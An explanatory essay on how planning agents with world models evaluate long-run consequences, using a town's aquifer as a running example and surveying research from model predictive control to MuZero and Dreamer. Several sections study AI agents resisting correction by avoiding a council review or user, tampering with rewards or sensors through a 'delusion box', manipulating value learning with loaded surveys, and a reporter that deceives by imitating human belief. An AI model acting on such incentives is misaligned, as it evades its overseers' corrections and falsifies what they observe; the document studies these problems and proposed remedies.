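# How planning agents with world models can evaluate long-run consequences

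## The parts of an agent that plans with a world model

A planning agent chooses what to do by predicting the consequences of possible actions and comparing them. It may be a robot arm, a program that runs a reservoir, or a language model working through a multi-step task. The agent has three parts. The world model predicts what will follow from taking an action in a given state. The planner searches over possible actions, and the evaluator scores the predicted futures so that the planner can keep the plan with the best score.

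Control engineers have long worked this way under the name model predictive control, often with equations of motion they wrote themselves. Learned world models came later. According to *On Learning to Think* (2015), the first system to pair a recurrent neural network that acts with a second one that predicts dates from 1990. The term "world model" has since been extended to video generators, simulators and systems that output predictions and actions together, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". For planning, the model's predictions have to depend on the action. A model trained on video alone, with no record of who did what, averages over whatever people did in the footage, so it is a poor tool for comparing actions.

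### The basic terms, and a town that needs water

Suppose a town needs a new water supply. It can build a pipeline, worth 40 for certain, or drill wells into the aquifer, the layer of rock beneath it that holds groundwater. With probability 0.7 the aquifer is robust, and the wells are worth 100. With probability 0.3 it is fragile, and the wells are worth minus 200 if the town keeps pumping, or minus 20 if it stops at the first decline in the water level. Each number is the total value to the town, in arbitrary units, of all the good and bad effects over the years that count.

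The *state* is the full condition of the world at one moment, here the type of aquifer, the water level, and the wells and pipes already in place. An *observation* is the part of the state that the agent sees, such as the reading from a test well. An *action* is what the agent does at one step (drill, build, pump for a year, or stop). A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each situation, such as "pump until the level first drops, then stop."

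A *reward* is a number attached to a single step, for instance the value of one year's water minus that year's costs. The *horizon* T is the number of steps over which consequences count. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks each further step's reward once more, and the *return* is the discounted sum along one future:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_{T−1}

In Zhu's version, the agent seeks the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over T steps, with no discounting. The expected sum is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

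The discount factor, γ, strongly affects how much distant consequences count in a plan. A benefit of 100 that arrives in fifty years counts as about 61 today if γ is 0.99 per year, about 8 if γ is 0.95, and about half a point if γ is 0.9. Anything beyond the planning horizon counts as zero. Whoever sets the discount factor and the horizon therefore decides how much the long run matters before the world model has predicted anything.

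### One decision, step by step

The agent first estimates the current state of its environment. It cannot observe the type of aquifer, so it assigns a probability to each possible type, initially 0.7 and 0.3, and updates these probabilities as readings come in.

The planner then proposes candidate plans. Two will do here: build the pipeline, or drill wells and never stop pumping. For each plan the world model produces rollouts, simulated futures that it runs forward one step at a time. Over many rollouts of the drilling plan, about seven in ten contain a robust aquifer and steady water, and the rest contain a fragile one that the town pumps to ruin. The evaluator gives 100 to each of the good futures and minus 200 to each of the bad ones, and the planner averages:

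0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−200) = 70 − 60 = 10

The pipeline scores 40, so the agent builds the pipeline. (The 10 holds only for a town that never stops pumping; a town that would stop at the first decline faces a different sum.)

In model predictive control, the agent carries out only the first action of the chosen plan. It then observes what happened, updates its estimate of the state, and plans again. Zhu gives a typical robotic version, in which the planner searches for the sequence of H actions whose predicted end point is closest to a goal, executes one action, and repeats the search. Replanning makes a mediocre world model usable because each new observation lets the agent correct the last prediction before the error grows.

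Researchers divide these agents into parts in different ways. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) describes a design by the computer scientist Yann LeCun in which a perception module estimates the state, an actor proposes action sequences and a world model predicts their results. A cost module evaluates those results, and the actor tries to keep the cost low. The module has two parts: a hard-wired cost for the present state, which represents basic needs such as hunger and pain and doesn't change with training, and a trainable critic that predicts the future hard-wired cost.

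At the other extreme, all the parts fit in one formula. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run. It considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen so far and gives more weight to those that a shorter program can generate. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward up to a fixed horizon. The weighted environments serve as the world model, the maximisation as the planner and the sum of rewards as the evaluator.

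*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses AIXI to show that this picture leaves out the agent's place in its environment. AIXI stands outside its environment, like a person playing a video game who sends button presses and receives pixels but is not part of the game. A real agent is part of the world it models. It is smaller than that world, so it cannot hold an accurate model of all of it, and its own choices are among the facts it would have to predict. The town's forecast has this problem too, because residents who read it may change how much water they use. The loop above treats the predicted score as a well-defined function of the action, which is an approximation for an agent inside its environment.

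### Learning only from what was rewarded

In model-free reinforcement learning, an agent learns without an explicit world model and is not trained to predict the next state. It tries actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that have tended to bring high rewards in similar situations. This works well when the agent can make many attempts and its failures do little harm. For example, a program can play millions of games against itself, and no one is harmed when it loses.

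To learn from reward that steady pumping ruins fragile aquifers, the town would have to ruin some. Zhu lists the general obstacles to learning from physical trials: they take time and money, exploratory actions can break things, and many real situations cannot be reset to the same starting point. A world model replaces these trials with what *On Learning to Think* calls "mental" ones, so the agent can simulate draining an aquifer many times without pumping any water.

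The two approaches can be combined. An agent can practise inside its world model until it has a good policy, then act on that policy directly, without searching before each decision. Either way, the result depends on the model's accuracy, which Zhu says is most in doubt for futures unlike the training data. A planner that compares unusual plans will often have to predict such futures.

### Why the long run is a difficulty of its own

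A world model makes it easy to try out plans, but its long-range predictions still need evidence. Short-range evidence is plentiful. When the model predicts tomorrow's water level, the difference between its prediction and the next day's reading becomes a training signal, and after a year it has hundreds of these corrections. A prediction about the aquifer in forty years gets only one correction, long after the town has made its choice.

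A long chain of short predictions is less reliable than the accuracy of each step suggests. If a model predicts each yearly step correctly with probability 0.98, and its mistakes are independent, it gets fifty years in a row right with probability of about 0.36. Real errors are rarely all-or-nothing, and some cancel out, but others compound because each step starts from the state that the previous step predicted.

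Replanning, the usual remedy, works when there are early signs of trouble. In the aquifer example, the early sign is the first decline in the water level. Some harms have no early sign, so an agent can observe and replan every year and see nothing wrong until the damage is done. Shortening the horizon to what the model predicts well only hides the problem. If the damage from pumping came in year twenty and the planner looked ten years ahead, the rollouts for a robust and a fragile aquifer would be nearly identical, and wells would look safe even if the aquifer were fragile.

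So the agent has to use a forecast instead of feedback. The forecast may come from a longer simulation, a learned estimate of the value of everything beyond the planning horizon (a value function), or a person's judgement. Each of these can be wrong in ways that nobody will notice in time to fix, and this causes most of the difficulty in evaluating distant consequences.

### World models that nobody built

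The three components need not be separate pieces of software. A network trained to act may have learned a world model even if its design doesn't explicitly include one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have learned one if it succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals.

The conditions are that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and that its transition probabilities (the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′) never change. The agent sees the full state, and every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of actions. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A simple goal is to bring about some state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can form ordered sequences, and a larger goal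 can offer a choice between sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The theorem then assumes competence. For every goal up to some depth n greater than 1, the agent must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the probability that the best possible policy would achieve, where δ is the failure rate. If it does, its choices alone determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

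|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the bound on the model's error falls from about 0.105 at depth 51 to about 0.033 at depth 501, so an agent that is competent at longer goals must have a more accurate model.

The proof uses the agent's choices between pairs of goals to estimate probabilities. For example, a pump might start on 80 per cent of attempts, and the agent's first action must commit it to one of two goals: that the pump starts at most r times in 100 attempts, or that it starts more than r times. A competent agent chooses "more than" when r is 60 and "at most" when r is 95. It switches near 80, and the switching point gives an estimate of the probability that the pump starts. An agent with a positive failure rate may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. Repeating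 this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model from behaviour, without inspecting the network.

The argument that an agent needs a world model applies only to goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal that must come true immediately after its first action, even if its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

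Their experiment tested what happens when the competence assumption fails. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The extraction still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate given by the bound. This is encouraging, though the environment was very small.

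The bound is weakest for rare events. With the same depth of 51 and failure rate of 0.1, a transition that happens once in a thousand tries has an error bound of about 0.007, nearly seven times its probability. An agent could treat such an event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. This is a problem for long-run evaluation because a rare transition can cause most of the harm.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise and to agents that see only part of the state, provided the failure rate is below one half. The goals in that proof still refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking time might make the partial-observability result false. The proof allows the agent to wander at random for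 any length of time before it reaches the state in question, which discounting would rule out.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption of even competence. They prove that if a deterministic agent acts only on the current state and is less than optimal, its failure rate will exceed any given level below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. Richens and colleagues had pointed out that even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it keeps to that rate at great enough depth, but the agents in the newer proof cannot keep to any such rate as depth grows. Lu and colleagues therefore give guarantees for one transition at a time, based on goals that depend on that transition alone. These guarantees are tighter where they apply (about 0.043 instead of 0.105 for the case worked above), and they fit an agent that knows some parts of its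 world well and others hardly at all. However, the certification procedure requires the true transition probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent has a known probability right but cannot determine an unknown one.

All of these results concern a model that an outsider can reconstruct from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they do not show that the agent uses such a model to plan. The theorem also does not supply an evaluator. The goals are supplied from outside as conditions on states and actions, and the agent succeeds if the condition is met. The town has no such statement of what it wants from its water supply over the next fifty years, and an agent would need one even if its model of the aquifer were perfect.

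## What the evaluator scores: rewards, sensor readings or predicted states

The designer of an evaluator must first decide which part of a predicted future it scores. A rollout of the town's next fifty years includes the amount of water in the aquifer, the readings from gauges in the wells, and perhaps a yearly mark that the town's auditors will enter as the agent's reward. While nobody interferes with the gauges or the marks, all three rise and fall together, so the choice hardly matters. But an agent that compares many plans will find some that do interfere, and such a plan can raise the readings while the water keeps falling.

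Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), devised a test for this problem. Their "delusion box" is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. An inner environment, which contains the aquifer, produces an observation oᵉ. The box applies a program d to it, so the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). The agent supplies d as part of each action, and at the start d changes nothing. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be sufficiently sure that the box exists. In the town's case, the box could be a gauge whose software the agent can update.

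In the formulas below, k is the current step, T is the horizon, and E_π is the average over the rollouts that the world model produces under policy π. The formulas leave out discounting.

### Maximising the reward signal

The simplest evaluator adds up the rewards that the world model predicts. The agent picks the policy π that maximises

E_π[ r_{k+1} + r_{k+2} + … + r_T ]

where r_t is whatever number arrives on the reward channel at step t. The auditors intend that number to track the state of the water supply, but only the number enters the formula.

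Ring and Orseau argue that this agent will program the box to deliver the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it would get without the box. With the box it expects at least p per step. Without it, the agent expects at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), even on the generous assumption that a world with no box would pay the full 1. The box therefore wins as soon as

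p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

The threshold for p is two thirds when honest work yields a reward of 0.5, and about 0.91 when it yields 0.9. Raising that reward only delays the switch, because exploration can bring p as close to 1 as necessary.

This agent can overwrite its reward while leaving the rest of each observation unchanged, so it can use its good picture of the world to protect its control over the reward. Ring and Orseau consider a simplified case in which the only alternative to the agent's own program is a useless one that earns nothing. They argue that the reward maximiser's best behaviour in this case is identical to that of an agent whose sole aim is to keep its own code intact. Such an agent may be an excellent long-range planner, but it would look after the aquifer only if a town without water were likely to cut off the agent's power.

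### Scoring observations when the right goal is uncertain

The problem remains if the evaluator ignores the reward channel and scores the observations themselves, for example by giving full marks if the gauge stays above 30 metres. Ring and Orseau's "goal-seeking" agent works like this, and it too uses the box, to feed itself the shortest series of observations that meets the goal. It does stop observing the world, because it has to overwrite the readings.

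Daniel Dewey's "value learner", which he proposed in 2011, scores the whole history, including the agent's own actions. It also avoids committing itself to one utility function (a rule that gives a number to each possible future). As Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, summarises the design, the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each that depends on observed behaviour. It picks the policy that maximises

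Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

Here each h is a complete history of actions and observations up to step T, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function given h. The agent therefore judges a plan partly by what it would learn along the way. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a sandwich-delivery drone that has to evaluate an action by the utility function it will have afterwards. The rule P(U | h) fixes in advance what counts as learning, so a physical change to the drone's memory does not count.

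The rule has to account for how the evidence was produced, though. Suppose the town's agent thinks it equally likely that residents want the cheapest water and that they want to protect a wetland. It can achieve a score of 100 if they want cheap water and 40 if they want the wetland. An honest survey would reveal which they want, for an expected score of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70. A survey with loaded questions would make everyone answer "cheapest". If the rule takes those answers at face value, the loaded survey scores 100 and the agent will run it. If the rule allows for the loaded wording, the answers carry no information and the probabilities stay at one half. A plan for cheap water would then score 100 if residents want cheap water and 0 if they want the wetland, for an expected score of only 50, so the agent will choose the honest survey.

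Armstrong (2015) studies this kind of manipulation in *Motivated Value Selection*. He points out that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent's existing values affect how willing it is to learn and how likely it is to interfere with the process. He reports a full solution for agents that hold probability distributions over utility functions, but more general agents may not fit that restriction.

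The value learner's response to the delusion box depends on the same details. Its history includes the instruction to the box, so a utility function can treat every later reading as worthless, in which case the agent gains nothing from the box. A function that treats the readings as accurate gives the box the highest utility. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, show that if a deterministic policy can reliably do the task, some function of the history avoids the problem by rewarding only that policy's actions. They concede that this is of little practical use, because it would usually be easier to program the policy directly.

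### Scoring the inferred state

People who care about the aquifer do not normally care about the gauge, except as evidence. Hibbard builds the evaluator on this distinction. His agent first finds the model q that best explains its history, giving more weight to shorter models. The model has internal variables, and z is one possible sequence of their values. The utility of a history is then

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

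that is, the average utility of the states the world might be in, weighted by how probable the model makes them. If a rollout contains a gauge that shows 50 metres because the agent rewrote its software, and a water level that has fallen to 20, the evaluator reads the 20.

Hibbard analyzes a small example world with three on/off variables, s, r and v. They run through a fixed cycle of seven configurations, except that on one step in a hundred s takes the opposite value. The agent observes s and v but never r. It scores 1 whenever one of its actions matches r, and 0 otherwise. It also has a switch that replaces both readings with values it chooses, which is a delusion box in its simplest form. After a training period the agent very probably has an accurate model of this world, including the hidden variable and the effect of the switch.

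The agent leaves the switch alone. Faking its readings would not raise its score, which depends on r, and would make r harder to match. The agent can infer r from accurate readings and match it nearly every time, but if the readings are blocked, it misses the random flips and its guesses get worse as they accumulate. Hibbard gives figures for his second example, in which the agent has to predict a variable that it does observe. Its average score is 0.875 with the readings and 0.5 without them. An agent that scores states therefore has its own reason to keep its sensors accurate.

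This reason disappears in a world without chance events, because an agent with an accurate model of such a world can predict everything without looking. Hibbard notes that the agent will then place no extra value on further observation. He shows that state scoring works in two examples but does not prove that it works in general.

State scoring also makes the evaluator depend on the model's accuracy. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while drying his hair. Hibbard considers such failures much simpler than self-delusion, but over fifty years they could do as much damage to an aquifer as any delusion box could.

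### Scoring with today's evaluator

An agent that scores the aquifer instead of the gauge might still alter the scoring function itself. Let θ stand for the evaluator's settings, with θ_t the settings in force at step t, and let R(S; θ) be the score that settings θ give to state S. An agent that maximises the scores it will actually receive has the objective

E_π[ R(S_{k+1}; θ_{k+1}) + … + R(S_T; θ_T) ]

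and can raise it by changing later settings so that everything scores well. Everitt and colleagues describe a remedy that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that rewrite themselves. The agent scores every future state with the settings it has now:

E_π[ R(S_{k+1}; θ_k) + … + R(S_T; θ_k) ]

In this approach, also called "model lookahead", today's evaluator scores the predicted futures, so a future with a dry aquifer gets a low score even if the evaluator in that future would rate it excellent. Today's evaluator can therefore penalise a plan to replace it before the agent carries out the plan, after which it could no longer penalise anything.

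Whether this design protects against the delusion box depends on what the current evaluator scores. If it scores the gauge reading, a future with a doctored gauge gets full marks, and the agent uses the box. If it scores the inferred state, using the box doesn't improve the score. Everitt and colleagues therefore treat tampering with the evaluator and tampering with its input as separate problems. They recommend using the current evaluator and basing its scores on the agent's beliefs about the state. Because changes to the agent's world model could change what those beliefs mean, they also have the agent plan with its current model.

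#### What happens when people want to correct it

The current evaluator may be wrong, and the people who built it may want to change it. Suppose it counts only cheap water, and the town council will review it next year and add the wetland. Under the current settings, fifty years of heavy pumping score 100, while the gentler pumping that would follow the review scores 60. The agent can arrange to miss the review, which lowers its score by 5. An agent that predicts the review will change how it pumps compares 95 for missing the review with 60 for attending, so it misses the review. An agent that plans as if it will always follow the current settings compares 95 with 100, so it attends.

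Everitt and colleagues derive the same split in a small grid world where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The evaluator at first wrongly rewards rocks, and a visit to the user's square corrects this. The agent can also change the evaluator's settings on two other squares. A standard reward maximiser changes them so that rocks and diamonds both earn reward, then collects both. Two other agents use the current evaluator and leave the settings alone. The one that foresees corrections walks around the user, while the one that ignores how corrections affect its later behaviour does not go out of its way to avoid the user.

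An agent that ignores corrections in this way does not resist the review, but it does not prepare for it either. Everitt and colleagues warn that it may put itself where it cannot achieve a newly received objective. It may drain the wetland this year because its current evaluator gives the wetland no value, then receive an evaluator next year that does, after the wetland can no longer be restored. The agent may also waste effort, for instance by pushing rocks into the goal area and later clearing them out to make room for diamonds. And it will not guard its evaluator against accidental damage, as an agent that resists correction would.

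These results depend on assumptions that a real town might violate. The evaluator must be private, meaning that its settings affect the world only through the agent's actions. If a neighbouring town could read the settings, the agent might gain by changing them to look like a more cooperative partner. A state's score must depend only on the state, not on which settings are in force when it occurs. For the agent that foresees corrections, changes to the evaluator must also reveal nothing about how the world works. If the council revised the evaluator only after commissioning a geological study, the agent would have a reason to provoke a revision to learn the study's result.

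The agent can instead treat corrections as evidence about what people want, much as Dewey's value learner does. It can then plan for several possible revisions at once and might spare the wetland in case someone turns out to care about it. Everitt and colleagues require that the expected outcome of this learning be the same whatever the agent does. This requirement rules out the loaded survey but still allows unpleasant ways of learning faster, such as forcibly interrogating the user. The agent may also disregard a genuine correction that it wrongly judges uninformative. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest applying the ignore-the-change rule to the learning process, so that people can switch it off if it goes wrong.

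### Planning in a world that differs from the real one

An agent that ignores corrections plans as if the council will not change its evaluator, even though its world model predicts that the council may. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, defines this kind of pretence precisely. He represents a world as a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which variables depend on which and a function attached to each variable. An edited copy of the diagram defines a counterfactual world. In his first example, a player adds up the throws of a green die and a red die. In the edited copy, the red die has a six on every face, so the score there is higher than in the original game with probability 5/6, the chance that the original red die shows something other than a six.

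A planning agent of this kind uses machine learning to build a model that deliberately differs from the real world. It finds the action that would maximise expected utility in that model, then takes that action in the real world. In the town's case, the original diagram would have an arrow from the council's review to the evaluator's later settings. The edited diagram would remove that arrow and use today's settings for every future score. In the edited model, missing the review would only lower the score by 5, so the agent has no reason to miss it.

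Holtman applies the method to an emergency stop button, an interlock that halts an agent before runaway self-improvement, and a terminal through which people can improve the reward function step by step. For the terminal, he claims only that the design suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate the process, not that the agent will never influence it. The edit also deliberately makes some forecasts wrong. For example, an agent that plans as if there were no reviews may sign a fifty-year pumping contract that the council will make it break.

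### Changes of ontology

State scoring assumes that someone can identify the right variable in the model. Hibbard acknowledges that designers write the utility function before the agent learns its model, so they can only supply a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and hope that it matches something in the learned model. It may match nothing, or several things. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) he adds that such a utility function has to depend on the agent's whole history, because the model does too. The match may therefore also shift as the agent learns more.

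Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) addresses this problem. An ontology here is the set of things and states that a model distinguishes. If the town's first model treats the aquifer as a single tank, "the water level" is one number and the evaluator can read it. A better model might divide the aquifer into ten thousand cells, each with its own pressure and salt content. That model no longer has a single water-level variable, so a utility function written for that variable has nothing to apply to.

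De Blanc describes each ontology as a finite set of states, with rules for how actions change them and what the agent senses in each. He looks for probabilistic maps between the old and new states that make the two models behave as nearly alike as possible, and then carries the old utilities across:

U_new(s′) = Σ_s φ(s | s′) · U_old(s)

where φ(s | s′) is the weight with which new state s′ corresponds to old state s. If a new state corresponds with weight 0.6 to an old state worth 100 and with weight 0.4 to one worth nothing, it gets 60. The method gives an answer, but it can only carry over distinctions that the old ontology contained. If the tank model had no place for salt, a full aquifer of fresh water and a full aquifer of brine may correspond to the same old state and receive the same score.

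Residents could easily judge the brine, because they know what they wanted the water for. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes that a system should reason the same way. People value many things as means to other things, so an observer can infer someone's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour, and can extend them to outcomes the person has never considered. If residents want water for drinking and irrigation, for example, then brine is worth very little to them. This approach helps with everything that people value as a means. The values at the bottom of the hierarchy serve no further purpose that the system could reason from, but they still have to be attached to something in the model.

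### The pointers problem

John Wentworth described the difficulty more generally in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He argues that people's values are functions of the latent variables in their own world models, which are the things a model infers but does not observe directly. A resident who wants the spring to stay healthy judges its health by the clear water and the frogs. The agent's model has other variables, and the problem is to find which of them, if any, correspond to the resident's concept of a healthy spring.

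Some of the resident's concepts may correspond to nothing. If she wants the spirit of the spring left in peace, even a perfect model of the aquifer contains no variable for it, so someone has to decide what would count as respecting her wish. Scoring her own estimate of the spring's health would not solve the problem, because she wants the spring to be healthy, not merely to believe that it is. An agent that maximised her belief could score well by painting the water and playing recordings of frogs, which would falsify her observations as the delusion box falsifies an agent's.

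The general concern in Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* is that a machine acts as its programmers wrote it, and the formal specification could match their intentions poorly. Soares discusses learning values from labelled examples as one way to improve the match. Such examples can fail, as the case of a guarded vault shows.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, describes a vault that holds a diamond. A learned model predicts what the vault's cameras will show after each possible sequence of actions by the security system, and a planner picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. A sequence that keeps thieves out can look identical on video to one that lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The model's internal state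 may still distinguish the two, because predicting the video requires modelling what would happen in the room.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes extracting that knowledge with a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?" People can train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer, but at least two different reporters would answer all of those cases correctly. One translates what the predictor has inferred into human terms and says what is true, while the other says what a person would believe after watching the video. They disagree only where the video would fool people, and by assumption the training data contain no correct labels for such cases.

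So the designers have to favour the truthful reporter by some means other than its answers. Simplicity is an unreliable guide because the simpler reporter may be the one that imitates human belief. Translation gets harder as the predictor's concepts diverge from ours, while a person stays about as hard to imitate. The report goes through a series of training strategies and, for each, describes a possible world in which training would still produce the imitating reporter. It deliberately rejects a strategy for a single conceivable failure, so many of the rejected strategies might work on actual networks. The vault example is, if anything, easier than long-run evaluation, because someone can open the door and check whether the diamond is there, whereas the town would have to wait decades to check the reporter's answer about the aquifer. Better-informed judges would help only if the reporter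 that informs them is the truthful one.

### Looking for a person's goals inside the model

Designers might also search the world model for the operator, the human whose goals the agent should serve, instead of the diamond. A good enough model presumably represents the operator, because it has to predict what people do. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes locating that representation, inferring the operator's utility function from it, and giving that function to the planner.

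The proposal first measures how competent a policy is at a given goal. For a policy π and a utility function U, it asks what fraction of randomly chosen policies would do at least as well as π by the standard of U, and takes the negative logarithm. If one policy in 1,024 does as well, the competence is 10 bits. The operator's probable goals are then those that are simple and at which the operator is competent:

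P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) × 2^(competence of the operator at U)

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U.

The formula is meant to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. Suppose the operator always takes a wrong turning on the way to work. A utility function that includes a liking for the detour fits her behaviour better and might raise her competence from 10 bits to 20. But if it takes 12 more bits to describe, it is still only a quarter as probable as one that values only getting to work, so the detour counts as an error. With a different measure of simplicity, the detour might count as a goal, and the proposal leaves the choice of measure open.

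The method has other, larger gaps. It needs a list of the computations inside the world model, and according to the proposal, it is unclear even in principle how to find them in a neural network. It also needs to run the model with the operator's policy replaced by other policies. A search for things that competently pursue simple goals could find chess programs, thermometers or evolution before it found the operator, so a separate classifier must identify her reliably. The utility function that the method infers for her might give its highest score to an outcome she would reject, and a planner that searches for high scores would pursue that outcome. So far the proposers have implemented only a very small example, with short lists of possible goals, policies and environments, and an agent that is not part of its world.

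In an update to the same post, two of its three contributors said the key difficulty was finding the operator inside the model and being able to replace her there. A commenter wondered whether solving this problem would make the rest unnecessary. If researchers understood a network well enough to find the agents it represents, they could watch which set of preferences became active while the system was talking to the operator, and point to that set.

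## Looking far ahead: simulated futures and learned value estimates

To account for damage in year forty, a planner can either simulate all forty years or use a value function to estimate the return from some earlier year onwards. Most current planners simulate a few steps and use a learned value for everything after that.

### The Bellman equation

Suppose the pipeline's value of 40 comes from water worth 2 units a year forever, at a discount factor of 0.95. The sum of the discounted yearly values, 2 + 1.9 + 1.805 + …, approaches 40. We can get the same number without adding up the whole series. A year from now, the same endless series of benefits will lie ahead, so the pipeline will again be worth 40. Discounted by one year, that is 38, and adding this year's 2 gives 40.

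The same trick works for any policy π. The return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … equals r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …), and the part in brackets is the return from the next state. Averaging over possible futures gives the Bellman equation:

V^π(s) = E[ r + γV^π(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state. In words, the value of a state is the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. For the best possible policy, the agent takes whichever action makes that sum largest:

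V*(s) = max_a E[ r + γV*(s′) ]

An agent can learn values by starting with a guess for every state and repeatedly moving each guess towards r + γV(s′) until the two sides of the equation agree. This method is called temporal difference learning. LeCun's trainable critic is a value function of this kind, with costs in place of rewards. In the pipeline example, each update carries information about later rewards back by only one year. If the first guess is 0 and each update replaces the guess completely, the estimates run 2, 3.9, 5.7 and so on, reaching about 37 after fifty updates.

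It travels faster if the agent simulates n steps before it uses the estimate:

V(s) ≈ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r_{n−1} + γⁿV(s_n)

With n = 10, the pipeline's estimate reaches 37 in five updates. Any error in V(s_n) is multiplied by γⁿ, which is about 0.6 here, so a longer rollout depends less on the value function but more on the world model, whose errors build up with every step.

Temporal difference learning makes slow feedback less of a problem because a record of any single year can update the value estimate for the state that year started from. Records of some aquifers in their first year of pumping and others in their thirtieth can therefore replace forty years of watching one aquifer. This works only if the state description includes everything that affects the future and some records cover the late stages. If no record shows a failing aquifer, the estimated value of that state is a guess,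 and the updates use that guess to estimate the values of earlier states.

### MuZero: searching a tree of imagined moves

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind agent that learned to play these games without being given their rules. MuZero has three learned functions. The first turns past observations into a hidden state. The second, the world model itself, takes a hidden state and a candidate action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. The third takes a hidden state and returns a value estimate and a policy, which gives a probability for each possible next action.

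To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible action sequences. Each simulation starts at the current state and works down the tree, at every state taking the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · π(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q is the average return that earlier simulations found after that action, π is the learned policy's probability for it, N counts visits and c changes only slowly. The search therefore prefers actions that have scored well or that the policy recommends, and the policy's influence fades as visits accumulate. When a simulation reaches a state that is new to the tree, the value function estimates the return from there. The agent adds the discounted rewards along the path, exactly as in the n-step formula, and updates Q for every action on the way. After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari video games, it picks an action with a probability that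 depends on how often the search visited each one.

Training starts from stretches of real play. MuZero runs its model forward five steps with the actions it really took and compares the predictions with what happened. The target for reward is the real reward, and the target for the policy is the search's visit counts. The target for value is the final result in board games. In Atari it is

u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

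where the u's are real rewards and ν is the value that the search found n steps later. A better value function improves the search, which in turn supplies better targets for the value function.

MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. Across 57 Atari games its median score was 2,041 per cent of a human tester's, against 1,921 per cent for the previous best agent. More search helped more in Go than in Atari. In Go, search with the learned model performed as well as search with the true rules even at ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than during training. In Atari the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the policy played well with hardly any search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model may have been less accurate.

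### Dreamer: practising in imagined futures

Dreamer agents use the same equation to train inside the world model instead of searching before each action. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, learned to play Minecraft in three phases. It first learned to predict video of people playing, given their mouse and keyboard actions. It then learned to imitate those actions and to predict rewards for several tasks. Finally, it trained its policy on rollouts of the world model, where a reward model scored each imagined step and a value function estimated the reward to come after the rollout ended.

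The value function trains on a target that blends rollouts of every length. In its standard form this target is

R_t = r_t + γ[ (1 − λ)V(s_{t+1}) + λR_{t+1} ]

With λ = 0, the λ-return is the one-step Bellman target. With λ = 1, it adds up all the rewards in the rollout and uses the value estimate V only at the end. Training then makes actions more likely if they led to a higher return than V predicted, and a penalty keeps the policy close to the human behaviour it first imitated.

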